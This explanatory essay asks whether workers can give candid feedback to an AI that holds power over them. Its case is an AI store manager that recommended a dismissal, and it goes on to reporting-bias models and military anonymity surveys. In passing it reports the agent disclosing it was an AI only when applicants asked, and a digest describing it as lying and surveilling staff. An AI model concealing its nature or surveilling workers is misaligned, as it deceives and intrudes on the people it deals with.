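# Can People Be Candid with an AI That Has Power over Them? Collecting and Judging Their Feedback

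## Who collects the feedback and what power they hold

Luna, an AI agent, has managed Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighborhood, since April 2026. An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, in Luna's case including email, a phone line and a bank card. Luna is a project of Andon Labs, a research startup that puts AI models in charge of real businesses to see where they fail. Luna sets the workers' shifts and rules, and in August 2026 one worker lost their job after Luna recommended firing them. When a system that asks workers or people who depend on a service for feedback can also affect their pay, hours or access, it is hard to know how far to trust their answers.

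Andon Labs took a three-year lease on the premises and gave Luna a budget of $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. Luna's only goal was to run a shop there at a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and advertised for staff on Indeed. It interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. With some applicants, it disclosed that it was an AI only if they asked.

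The dismissed worker had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal if the lateness continued. But the handbook was no longer in Luna's memory, as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) recounts, and Luna did not act on the lateness for weeks. Andon Labs then had Luna search its memory for the rules and "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". A survey designer would call this a leading question. Luna first proposed a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after a human manager prompted it further and told it that earlier warnings existed, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna did not tell the worker itself and advised that this was best done in a conversation,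 meaning by a human, as Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) reports.

Press accounts differ on whether Luna, an AI store manager that runs on Anthropic's model Claude, fired a human worker. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, used the word "fired", and KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from December, credits Luna with the decision. In Bernama's *AI Store Manager Recommends Firing 1st Human Employee In San Francisco* (2026), Luna only "recommends" it. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, thought the humans had more or less led Luna to that outcome. Andon Labs itself wrote that an AI boss "has fired a human employee", but admitted in the next sentence that "we had to remind her to act". The sequence of events supports the weaker wording, since Luna recommended a dismissal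 at its owner's prompting and Andon Labs then dismissed the worker.

Andon Labs is also the legal employer of everyone in the shop, on guaranteed pay. At the launch, the company wrote, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," and then added, "For now" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). How much this protects employees depends on how often the lab overrules Luna. According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, it steps in only when Luna makes an illegal or unethical decision. If that is the working rule, a recommendation that is lawful and fits the store's policy will probably go through, and an employee would be unwise to treat Luna's opinion as mere advice. However, one dismissal is weak evidence of a rule.

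Luna can do a fair amount to its staff, short of dismissal, without asking anyone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from the shop's second week, lists hiring and scheduling among the things the agent controls and gives changes to employee schedules as an example of a decision no human had approved first. Asked whether it could fire people, Luna answered "technically yes". It also runs the shop partly through security cameras. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, a machine-written digest of news coverage, lists surveillance of employees among the harms.

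### Candor, power and bias

The respondent is the person whose preferences, complaints or wellbeing are in question, and the collector is the person, organization or AI system that asks the questions and receives the answers. Respondents are candid when what they report matches what they believe or feel. Suppose Luna emailed the staff to ask how they were finding the job. An employee who thought the schedule was chaotic but replied that everything was fine would not be candid. A worker who sincerely blamed Luna for a fault in the payment system would be candid even if Luna had not caused it, because candor does not require accuracy.

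Power over the respondent is the ability to change, at one's own discretion, something the respondent cares about, such as pay, work, access or punishment. A time clock that docks ten dollars for every late arrival affects a worker's pay, but it has no discretion, so nothing the worker writes in a survey will alter the deduction. Luna could overlook lateness for weeks and then stop, so workers have a reason to please a manager with that much discretion.

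However, people's answers depend on how much power they believe the collector has, and they may believe it has more or less than it does. Barmann writes that before the dismissal, Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought the snacks anyway, apparently without fear of the boss. A lenient manager may also become stricter if its owner replaces the underlying model. Reports disagree about which version of Claude was running Luna in August (The Star has Opus 4.8 and The Next Web has Sonnet 4.6), and by December the tablet on the shop counter displayed the name of a newer one, Claude Fable 5.2. Lukas Petersson, the co-founder of Andon Labs, told reporters that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals". A worker deciding how frank to be in April had to guess how a model that did not yet exist would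 behave as a manager.

If fear or politeness pushes answers in one direction, the result is response bias, and it behaves quite differently from ordinary random error. Write each answer as

answer = true view + *b* + *e*

where *e* is random error, which averages out to zero across many people (a bad morning, a misread question), and *b* is the systematic shift. In an average over *n* respondents the random part shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The shift does not shrink at all. Imagine a large employer whose staff would rate their jobs at 5 out of 10 on average if they felt free to, whose caution adds one point, and whose answers scatter with a standard deviation of 2. A survey of 25 people will give about 6, with a standard error of 0.4. A survey of 400 will also give about 6, now with a standard error of 0.1. The employer has paid for sixteen times as many answers and become more certain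 of the wrong number.

Worse, the employer cannot detect the shift from the ratings alone, because a second employer whose staff honestly feel 6 out of 10 would receive the same data. Telling the two apart requires asking in a different way, checking a record of what people did, or surveying a group that had nothing to fear.

There is little reason to expect *b* to be the same for everyone. Someone with rent due and no other job offers has more reason to give a less candid answer than a student who works weekends, so the bias may be largest among the people whose complaints matter most. If *b* were the same for everyone, a collector could at least compare one month with the next, or one shop with another.

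Voice is a related idea from research on organizations. It means speaking up to those in charge with suggestions, concerns or complaints, often without being asked. A failure of voice leaves them with missing information, rather than the false answers that result from a failure of candor. A worker may answer every survey question truthfully and still never mention something the survey left out. A manager who receives no complaints therefore cannot tell whether workers are satisfied or keeping their concerns to themselves.

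### How answers become training data

The accuracy of feedback also matters because developers use some of it to build AI systems. They train models on preference data, which are human judgments, often choices between two AI outputs. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* notes that many people credit ChatGPT's breakthrough to human feedback during training.

In the usual method, a language model writes two replies to the same request and a person picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give any reply a numerical score. In the standard version, the predicted probability that a person prefers reply A, with score *r*A, to reply B, with score *r*B, is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)), where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The prediction therefore depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores predict an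 even split, and a lead of one point predicts that A wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit the predictions to the recorded choices. The developer then trains the original model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can score far more replies than any group of people could, but because it learns from people's choices, its scores also reflect any reason they had to choose something other than what they preferred.

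### Who asks, who sees, who decides

The "collector" of feedback may be more than one party. One party may ask the question, another may see the answer, and a third may make decisions about the respondent. In an ordinary conversation with a boss, the boss does all three. When software is in the middle, these roles are often split, and the respondent may have no way of knowing who does what.

| Respondent | Who asks | Who sees the answer | Who decides something about the respondent |
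|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot user giving a thumbs-up | The chatbot's interface | The developer | Ordinarily nobody |
| Job applicant interviewed by an AI | The AI interviewer | The employer's recruiters | A human recruiter |
| Courier managed by an app | The app | The platform company | The app, under the company's rules |
| Luna's staff | Luna | Luna and Andon Labs | Luna on shifts; Andon Labs on dismissal, with Luna's recommendation |

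Chatbot users have the least to lose by being candid. A thumbs-down may end up in the developer's preference data, but there seems to be little reason for anyone to hold it against the user. If the ratings mislead, the cause is probably haste or a liking for flattery rather than fear of consequences.

For the applicant, the asker is a machine with no say in the matter, but the answers travel to someone who has one. Telling the applicant that "it's only a computer" gets the situation backwards, because the person who matters is the one who reads the transcript. (Luna's own job interviews were a different case, since Luna both held the calls and made the offers.)

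The courier works under algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or discipline workers. When the app that assigns deliveries also collects feedback about the shift, the company receiving the feedback has power over the courier. The company may keep the survey answers separate from the software that assigns work, but the courier usually has no way to check, and a cautious one will answer as if the two were connected.

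Luna's staff are the most complicated case because both Luna and Andon Labs have power over them. Luna sets the shifts. Andon Labs employs the staff, can go through Luna's records and makes the final decision on a dismissal. An employee might prefer that Luna not see a complaint about Luna, but has more reason to worry about Andon Labs if the complaint is about the whole experiment.

Journalists have put the question to these workers, and the published answers conflict. One employee told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". According to Ynetnews, employees described reporting to an algorithmic boss as "nauseating" and "disgusting". The workers may hold different views, or the same people may have told reporters different things. The journalists had no power over anyone's job, which should have made it easier to be candid. But Andon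 Labs was among their readers, and withholding a name does little to hide the speaker. Pirate Wires describes its source as a part-timer who was there from the start and was one of the three people Luna had hired before the dismissal. His employer could quickly work out who he was. He was still rude about Luna, which fits his view that Luna hardly mattered. It is harder to guess whether he would have been as blunt about Andon Labs.

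### Two questions in one

"Can people be candid with an AI that has power over them?" combines two changes from the ordinary case of a neutral person asking for feedback. The asker is now a machine and has power over the people answering. Either change alone could affect the answers, and their effects could be opposite. People might tell a machine things they would be embarrassed to tell a person, but they might not tell anyone with power over them, human or machine, things that could get them fired. Very positive or very negative survey results at Andon Market would not show how much each change had contributed.

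It is better, then, to ask two separate questions. The first is what changes when a machine asks instead of a person, with the asker's power held fixed. The second is what changes when the asker has power, with the kind of asker held fixed. Employers, armies and governments were surveying people who depended on them long before AI, so there is older evidence on the second question. An experiment that varies the kind of asker and its power independently can measure each effect separately and show whether they interact. Power may affect answers less when its holder seems too dim to use it, as Luna seemed to at least one of its staff, or more when its holder is always running and keeps every message.

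The remedy also depends on why people hold back. If staff at Andon Market disliked confiding in software, Andon Labs could send a person to ask them instead. If the problem were Luna's power over them, a person from Andon Labs would be no better, because the lab has power over them too. The staff would need someone who could keep their answers from both Luna and the lab.

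## Predicting how power will change an answer

Before sending out a survey, a collector can predict which way power will push the answers and whose answers it will push furthest. To do this, the collector has to guess what each group of respondents stands to gain or lose by giving one answer rather than another, and how much they mind giving a false one.

### A model of a single answer

Take a shop assistant whose true satisfaction with her job is *t* on a scale from 0 to 10. Her manager controls her shifts and asks her for a rating. She reports the number *r* that makes

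*k*·*r* − *c*(*r* − *t*)²

as large as possible. Here *k* is what she expects each extra point to bring her: the chance that someone traces the answer to her and acts on it, times what is at stake per point. If she puts that chance at one in five, and a point would then be worth 10 to her in better shifts, *k* is 2. The other quantity, *c*, is the discomfort of misreporting. Because the model squares the gap between *r* and *t*, small untruths cost little and large ones a lot. With *c* at 0.5, being one point off costs her 0.5 and being four points off costs her 8.

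Raising the rating a little brings in *k* per point and adds discomfort at a rate of 2*c*(*r* − *t*). She does best by going up until the two rates are equal, so *k* = 2*c*(*r* − *t*), which rearranges to

*r* = *t* + *k*/(2*c*)

The last term is the response bias, now written in terms of its cause. Few people would do this calculation, but anyone who shades an answer a bit more when more depends on it behaves roughly as if they had.

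With *c* at 0.5, the shift equals *k*. Suppose the assistant depends on the job and has a true satisfaction of 4 and a *k* of 2. She reports 6. A colleague who has another income and doesn't fear the manager has a true satisfaction of 5 and a *k* of 0, so he or she reports 5. The assistant is less satisfied but looks happier, and a manager trying to help the unhappier worker would help the wrong one. This reversal happens whenever the less satisfied person's shift exceeds the other's by more than the difference between their true views. Here the shifts differ by two points and the true views by one.

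If everyone in the shop had the same *k* and the same *c*, the damage would be much milder. Workers at 3, 5 and 7 would report 5, 7 and 9. The level would be wrong, but the manager could still see who was least happy and by how much. At the top of the scale, workers at 8, 9 and 10 would all report 10, so the manager couldn't tell them apart. Because a worker at 9 can add only one point, equal pressure also raises the average less in a contented workforce than in a miserable one. Even with an equal *k*, comparisons between workers become unreliable if they differ in how much they mind lying. A worker with a *c* of 0.25 adds four points where the assistant adds two.

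The economists Frankel and Kartik (2019) study nearly the same model in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. In their model, a person's report equals the truth plus *m*·*β*·*γ*, which matches the formula above when *c* is 0.5. They split *k* into the stakes common to everyone (*m*), the weight the decision gives to the report (*β*) and how much this particular person cares about the decision (*γ*). If *γ* is the same for everybody, a decision maker who knows the size of the shift can recover the truth exactly from the reports. If *γ* varies, some information is lost, and more is lost as the decision gives the reports more weight. For example, if *m* is 1 and *γ* varies as much as the truth does, independently of it, their formulas imply that reports account for 80% of the variation in true views when *β* is 0.5, 50% when *β* is 1 and 20% when *β* is 2. Frankel and Kartik conclude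 that a decision maker should commit in advance to giving such data less weight than it will seem to deserve once collected.

*Muddled Information* (2019), a related article by the same two economists, shows that letting additional observers see what people do can leave the existing observers worse informed. This could happen at Andon Market. If staff know that Andon Labs can read whatever they write to Luna, their messages could affect their relationships with both, and Luna may learn less than it would from a private channel.

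The formula assumes that each extra point is worth the same, but many real decisions depend on a cutoff. Suppose the manager ignores every rating of 5 or above but has an awkward talk with anyone below it, and that avoiding the talk is worth 2. With *c* at 0.5, a lie of up to two points is worth telling. Everyone whose true satisfaction lies between 3 and 5 reports exactly 5, so the assistant at 4 can't be told apart from the others who give that answer. The most miserable workers, those below 3, tell the truth because reaching 5 would take too big a lie. A collector who knows the cutoff should expect many answers at or just above it.

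### When complaining pays, and when it seems useless

So far *k* has been positive, which pushes ratings up, but it is negative when reporting hardship brings help. For example, a charity that uses an AI system to decide which families get food parcels might ask each family how well it is managing. If a family's honest answer is 5, *k* is −2 and *c* is 0.5, the family reports 3. Frankel and Kartik mention the same behavior in citizens who try to game the eligibility rules of a targeted policy.

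The sign of *k* can differ between two questions on one form. The family may understate how well it is managing and overstate how good the charity's service is. Adding the two answers into a single wellbeing score would mix a downward shift with an upward one. So the collector has to work out *k* for each question, using what respondents believe about the decision rather than the actual rules. If half the couriers on a delivery app have heard that it gives extra work to people with money trouble, and the other half have heard that it drops them, their answers will shift in opposite directions, and the average may be about right even though nearly every individual answer is wrong.

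When *k* is zero, the model predicts candor, but it assumes that the person answers. Speaking up is usually optional and takes effort. Let *q* be the chance that speaking up leads to an improvement, *g* the value of that improvement to the worker, and *f* the burden of speaking up, in time and risk. She speaks only if *q*·*g* is greater than *f*. Suppose a fix to the schedule is worth 50 to her, but she sees a 2% chance of getting it and the burden of writing the complaint is 2. Her expected gain is only 1, so she stays quiet even if she fears no one. *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, by Knoll, Neves and colleagues, reviews earlier research and identifies a sense of vulnerability and the perceived futility of speaking as the most important reasons employees withhold their views.

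This kind of silence can bias an average even if every answer is honest. If five of ten workers have a true satisfaction of 3 and the other five have 7, the true average is 5. If three of the unhappy workers have given up on surveys, the remaining seven average about 5.9. The bias can also go the other way. Contented people have little to gain from a change, so their *g* is small, and an open comment box may collect mostly grievances. The collector needs to know which group has stopped answering. A promise of confidentiality will do little to bring back people who stopped because nothing ever changed.

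Under a weak manager, employees can be less afraid to speak up but also less hopeful that it will help. The Andon Market employee who was rude about Luna may also have seen little point in telling it about a problem.

### Does a knowing manager correct for it?

A manager who expects inflated ratings could subtract the inflation. Whether this works was a central question in the theory of strategic communication, which began with the extreme case in which lying carries no penalty. Economists call this cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled an informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message but wants something somewhat different. They proved that the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth, and that under certain conditions messages carry more information when the two sides' interests are closer.

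If the shop assistant's cost of lying, *c*, is 0 and she wants only the highest rating she can get, whatever the truth, she writes 10. Everybody else does the same, so the manager learns nothing. Wolitzky's lecture notes, *Cheap Talk* (2024), give this as a standard case in which no informative outcome exists.

But she may not want to look as happy as possible, since a manager who thinks she is delighted won't fix the schedule. Suppose she wants the manager to believe she is one point happier than she is, and the manager beforehand thinks every level from 0 to 10 is equally likely. In Wolitzky's example, each range of answers has to be wider than the one below it by four times the gap between what the two sides want, which here is four points. Only two ranges fit on the scale, from 0 to 3 and from 3 to 10. Someone at 3 would like the manager to believe 4, which is equally far from the midpoints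 of the two ranges, 1.5 and 6.5, so she has no preference between them. The assistant is at 4, so she gives the answer for the upper range, "fine", and the manager's best guess is 6.5. If the gap is only a quarter of a point, four ranges fit, with widths of 1, 2, 3 and 4. She then falls between 3 and 6, and the best guess is 4.5. If the gap is two and a half points or more, the manager learns nothing from her answer.

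The lower ranges are narrower because someone who wants to look happier than she is has no reason to claim to be miserable. When people are under pressure to sound happy, a complaint deserves more weight than praise. The theory also always allows for an outcome, which economists call babbling, in which the manager ignores the answers and the staff therefore put no useful information into them. Many annual staff surveys may well have ended up this way.

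Real people are reluctant to lie, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds that reluctance to the Crawford and Sobel model. The reluctance can come from conscience, for which Kartik cites experiments, from the risk that an audit will expose the lie, or from the work of faking evidence. In the outcome Kartik analyzes, nearly everyone exaggerates. People with low true values can still be told apart by their answers, but people with high ones bunch together at the top. The receiver allows for the exaggeration, so she is not systematically fooled.

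That puts honest people at a disadvantage. If the manager knows that staff add two points and subtracts two from every rating, a truthful 4 from the assistant will be read as a 2. The assistant has to inflate her rating to be understood correctly. An appeal for honesty will therefore achieve little if each worker expects the others to ignore it.

An earlier paper by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) found that if true values have no upper limit, inflated messages can still reveal everything, and only naive receivers are deceived. A 0-to-10 scale has a limit, so even a sophisticated manager will lose information at the top. Lower down, the manager needs to know how much people inflate their answers to subtract the right amount. Surveys by employers, armies and governments give some idea of how much, and it varies with the question and the group.

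### Agreeing with the boss

Power can push answers toward whatever the supervisor already thinks, instead of pushing them up. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) describes this effect in subjective performance evaluation, where a supervisor's judgment takes the place of a measured result. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the mechanism. A boss has a rough estimate of some quantity and pays an employee to find a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can judge the employee's work only by comparing it with other estimates, including the boss's own. The employee then gains by finding out what the boss thinks.

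A small change to the reporting model illustrates this, though the result is much simpler than Prendergast's own model. A penalty for differing from the manager replaces the reward for high ratings, and that penalty is as strong as the discomfort of lying. The best report is then halfway between the truth and the manager's opinion. If the manager thinks the new schedule deserves a 7, an assistant who privately gives it a 4 reports 5.5. If the manager gives it a 2, she reports 3. She looks more satisfied than she is in the first case and less satisfied than she is in the second, even though the manager has the same power over her in both.

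This fits a question like "Is the new schedule working?" better than "How happy are you?", because managers are less likely to think they know an employee's feelings better than the employee does. It also makes the wording of the question matter more. An AI manager that writes "I'm glad the new rota has solved the weekend problem, how are you finding it?" has already told staff which answer it expects.

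Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up some incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disagreed, showing that a suitably designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. Their result doesn't help a worker whose boss has no such contract and rewards people on impression. Overcoming Bias raises a different objection: the theory gives bosses a reason to hide their opinions until the employee has reported, but real bosses of yes-men tend to announce them. One explanation it offers is that those bosses have superiors who will think less of them if their staff disagree with them. If so, a human manager who has to show Andon Labs' investors a contented workforce, for example, would put pressure on workers to say they are content, whether or not they are.

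### Fear that workers bring with them

In all of these economic models, people respond to the stakes they face. But psychologists who study silence at work think much of it is habit. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) reports four studies of taken-for-granted beliefs about when and why speaking up is risky or inappropriate. The first used interviews at a large corporation and found that such beliefs lay behind a reluctance to make even suggestions that would help the company.

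They identified five such beliefs, including that managers feel they own current practices and will take criticism of them personally, and that nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution. From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012) summarizes the other three as the beliefs that speaking up harms careers, that one should not go over the boss's head and that one should not embarrass the boss. These beliefs can keep people quiet even when they don't feel frightened. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as writing that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place."

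Detert and Edmondson suggested that people learn these rules from parents, teachers and coaches, and then stop checking whether they hold. In the model, the assistant answers according to a *k* she learned elsewhere. Suppose her new employer keeps survey answers away from everyone who sets shifts, so the true *k* is 0. If her last manager punished complaints, she may still act on a *k* of 2 and report 6. She may also leave the comment box empty because she has no solution to propose for the schedule, and changing the stakes would not fix that. The theory therefore predicts that answers will lag behind reforms, and that two people with the same job and protection can answer differently because of where they worked before.

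Knoll and colleagues added evidence that workplaces also teach such beliefs. They surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organizations and found that members of the same team or organization tended to share them. The shared beliefs helped explain people's motives for staying silent even after the researchers accounted for how open the manager was and how welcoming the organization seemed. However, the data could not show how the beliefs developed over time, so it is unclear how far they cause the silence. None of these studies showed that beliefs about human bosses carry over to software. Workers who think an AI boss cannot feel embarrassed might stop worrying that criticism will embarrass it, but a belief that speaking up harms careers would still apply.

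### Pressure from everyone else

The economist Timur Kuran studied pressure from a whole community. He distinguished the preference a person conveys to others from the private preference the person would express without social pressure. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines preference falsification as choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. Kuran's account also includes an equivalent of *c*. He says people "derive utility from the act of expressing their preferences", as quoted in *Can "Preference Falsification" Be Defeated?*, so they lose some of that utility when they hide a view, even if no one finds out.

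Now suppose the shop assistant's *k* depends on her coworkers' answers, because the manager asks for ratings in a group chat, where a lone complainer stands out. Let everyone's true satisfaction be 4, let *c* be 0.5, count any rating of 6 or more as praise, and let *k* be four times the share of the staff who give praise. If everyone praises the job, *k* is 4 and each person reports 8, so they all keep praising it. If nobody does, *k* is 0 and each person reports 4, so they all stay frank. The same people with the same private views can settle into either pattern. If the share who give praise falls below half, *k* drops below 2, reports drop below 6, and the rest of the staff stop giving praise too.

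A collector who saw ratings fall from 8 to 4 in a month might look for something that had gone wrong that month, when the only change was that a few people had spoken up. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why widely disliked policies can appear popular and why communist governments fell so suddenly. The mechanism depends on people expecting others to learn their answers, so asking each worker separately would weaken it, unless the staff expect their answers to become known anyway.

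### When the wish itself has changed

In every case so far, the assistant knows she would rather have something better. Suppose instead that she spent her first year wanting fixed days off, never got them, and rated her job 4. By the second year she has stopped wanting them. Her true satisfaction is now 6, and she reports 6 to a stranger who has no power over her. Her answer is candid, but it is the same number she would have given if her true satisfaction were still 4 and she had added two points under pressure.

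An adaptive preference is a wish that has shrunk to fit what is available. In *Sour Grapes* (1983; online edition 2016), Elster took the idea from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster objected to counting only satisfaction, which would mean that keeping the fox from the grapes does no harm because he no longer wants them. The fox thinks they are sour, Elster argued, only because he is convinced he will not get any. The economist Amartya Sen similarly worried about measuring wellbeing by happiness, because a person who is hungry, ill and without shelter can still score highly after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies" (quoted by Ingrid Robeyns in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*).

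The definitions differ in ways that affect how to read survey answers. Elster defines adaptation as an unconscious process, whatever its result. Serene Khader, a philosopher, counts a preference as adaptive only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and we think the person would not have formed it in better ones. The assistant has probably adapted by Elster's definition but may not have by Khader's, since a person can flourish without fixed days off.

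The evidence is mixed on how common this is. Robeyns describes work by Tania Burchardt on people born in Britain in 1970. It found that among 16-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. Some who left may have lowered their hopes, but others may have wanted to stay and needed a wage. Khader warns against mistaking practical obstacles for psychological ones. David Clark reviewed the evidence in development studies and found only limited support for the adaptation argument.

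Anonymity would not change the assistant's 6, because she is hiding nothing. A manager also shouldn't assume that contented staff have given up, because that would make it easy to dismiss any answer the manager disliked. The manager would learn more by offering her the fixed days for a few months and then asking whether she wants to go back.

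## Estimating the effect from surveys by employers, armies and governments

Theory can predict the direction in which power will bias people's answers, but measuring the size of the bias requires data. An ideal test would ask two similar groups the same question, with one group's answers visible to someone who has power over them and the other's visible to nobody. Armies have come closest to running this test. They have unusually wide powers for an employer, and they regularly ask their staff about things the staff would rather keep from them.

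### Soldiers' symptoms

The US Army requires soldiers to fill in a questionnaire, the Post-Deployment Health Assessment, in the 30 days before they come home. It covers depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and suicidal thoughts. A health professional then goes through the answers with each soldier and can refer them for treatment, and the answers go on the soldier's medical record. In 2008, 3,502 soldiers from one infantry brigade completed it as they prepared to leave Iraq. Army researchers led by Colonel Christopher Warner invited 2,500 of them to also answer the same questions anonymously, and 1,712 did.

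According to Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems*, 4.2% of soldiers met the criteria for depression or PTSD on the routine form, compared with 12.1% on the anonymous one. Reports of suicidal thoughts rose from 1.2% to 4.7%. Worries about conflict with a spouse or family, which carry less stigma, rose proportionally less, from 5.4% to 8.6%. Soldiers feared for their careers and their standing with superiors and comrades. Many also believed that admitting to symptoms would delay their trip home, although that was never official Army policy.

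Of the soldiers who screened positive on the anonymous form, 20.3% said they were uncomfortable answering the routine one honestly, far fewer than the gap between the two forms' results would suggest. Perhaps a soldier who ticks "no" to get home on time doesn't feel uncomfortable about it. If so, asking people whether they felt free to be honest will make a survey's answers seem more honest than they are.

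This was not a randomized test. The routine figures cover the whole group, while the anonymous answers came from volunteers, and soldiers with symptoms may have been more willing to volunteer. That could explain part of the gap, but not all of it. The 12.1% amounts to about 207 soldiers. Even if none of the 1,790 soldiers who skipped the anonymous form had depression or PTSD, those 207 would be 5.9% of all 3,502, still more than the 4.2% on the routine form. The same assumption gives 2.3% for suicidal thoughts, against 1.2%.

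The comparison also assumes that the anonymous answers are the true ones. Medical records provide a check that doesn't depend on this assumption. *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis* (Nevin, 2009) compared records with the answers that 15,195 US service members gave on a similar mandatory form before deploying to Afghanistan. The answers were a poor guide to who had recently received a diagnosis. Some people may have forgotten their diagnosis or misread the question, but it is hard to attribute this result to exaggeration on an anonymous form, because the study didn't use one.

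A bigger difficulty is that Warner's two forms differed in more than whether soldiers gave their names. Soldiers also knew that someone would act on the routine form. To measure the effect of giving a name alone, researchers would have to promise everyone that nothing would happen to them because of their answers, and then ask only some of them for their names.

Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012), in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, did almost exactly this with 611 British personnel in Iraq in early 2009. They handed out two versions of a questionnaire alternately, one anonymous and one that asked for a name, date of birth, service number and addresses. Both groups were told that taking part was voluntary, that commanders would not see individual answers and that nobody would be referred for care. Alternating is less secure than randomizing because someone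 could work out which version was next. But the researchers saw nobody swapping forms, and the two groups were similar in age, rank and exposure to combat.

Fifteen people in the anonymous group (4.8%) had probable PTSD, compared with five in the identified group (1.7%). The rates of common mental disorders were 22.9% and 18.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The gap was larger for common mental disorders (4.8 percentage points) than for PTSD (3.1), so the data don't support the conclusion that names matter only for PTSD. The larger gap was not statistically significant because chance produces bigger swings in a common condition than in a rare one, and the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from about −2 to 11 points. The PTSD result is also fragile, since it would not have been significant if two of the 15 people had scored just below the cutoff.

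The same questionnaire listed 11 possible obstacles to getting help. Anonymous respondents were more likely to agree that they would be seen as weak (46.6% against 34.2%) and that getting help would be too embarrassing (41.6% against 32.5%). They were hardly more likely to agree that it would affect their careers (41.8% against 41.1%) or that their leaders would blame them. People may have believed the promise about commanders and mostly been hiding embarrassment. However, anonymous respondents were also twice as likely to say that leaders discourage the use of mental health services, a criticism people might well keep from their commanders. One or two of these differences could be due to chance, because there were 11 comparisons and no correction for making so many.

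Sixteen people in the anonymous group left the question about their sex blank, and nobody in the identified group did. About one in nine respondents was a woman, so a woman who also gave her rank and service might have been easy to pick out. Some people in the anonymous group may not have believed that their answers were anonymous.

### How many of the people with something to hide hid it?

For someone collecting feedback, the share of affected people who concealed their condition is more useful than a ratio, which makes rare conditions look dramatic, or a difference in percentage points, which makes them look trivial. If 12.1% of soldiers had symptoms and only 4.2% admitted them, then 65% of those with symptoms (7.9 out of 12.1) concealed them. This is only a rough estimate, because it assumes that the anonymous answers are true and that the two groups are alike. For the American brigade,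 *Response bias, weighting adjustments, and design effects in the Army Study* (Kessler, Heeringa and colleagues, 2013) also gives the figures for PTSD alone.

| Group and problem | Identified form | Anonymous form | Share of those affected who hid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, suicidal thoughts | 1.2% | 4.7% | 74% |
| US, PTSD symptoms | 3.3% | 7.7% | 57% |
| US, family conflict | 5.4% | 8.6% | 37% |
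| UK, probable PTSD | 1.7% | 4.8% | 65% |
| UK, common mental disorders | 18.1% | 22.9% | 21% |

How candid people are seems to depend a good deal on the kind of problem they are asked about. Soldiers in the American brigade were about twice as likely to hide suicidal thoughts as family conflict, even though the same officials would read both answers.

The effect of the British promises is less clear. They made no visible difference for PTSD, but there were only 20 cases in all, so the true British figure could be anywhere from about 10% to nearly 90%, rather than the 65% reported. The 21% for common mental disorders is more encouraging, though the British and American researchers used different questions, and the British personnel answered in the middle of a deployment, with no flight home at stake.

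Kessler and colleagues worked on Army STARRS, a much larger study of suicide in the US Army that surveyed more than 95,000 soldiers. They wanted names so they could link answers to Army records. Civilian academics held the data, promised never to give the Army identifying information, and explained the security measures in half-hour sessions. Soldiers could take part without giving a name, and between 21% and 31% of respondents in the three surveys did so.

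Kessler and colleagues found that soldiers who gave their names reported slightly more mental disorder than those who did not, the opposite of what one would expect if giving a name made people hide their symptoms. But the comparison can't rule out that effect, because the soldiers chose whether to give their names, and a guarded person may withhold both a name and a symptom. It does show that many soldiers will report a mental health problem under their own names if outsiders hold the answers and explain carefully how they will be handled.

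Results from experiments outside the military are just as mixed. In Kessler and colleagues' review of earlier research, some experiments found that anonymity increased reports of embarrassing behavior and others found no effect, sometimes for the same behavior. In experiments that varied the risk of disclosure, fewer people took part only when disclosure was virtually certain and the information could harm them. The Army's routine screening meets both conditions, but soldiers can't refuse it, so those who would have declined may have answered falsely instead.

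### Support for rulers

Surveys under authoritarian rule might be expected to show the largest distortions, because a government can do far worse things to a respondent than delay a flight. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) sets out four conditions for any distortion. Respondents must have an audience in mind, such as the interviewer, a spouse, the police or an employer. They must also think that this audience can learn or guess their answer, think they know which answer it prefers, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. If any of the four conditions is missing, the pressure on the answer disappears, and in the example of the shop assistant rating her job, *k* would be zero.

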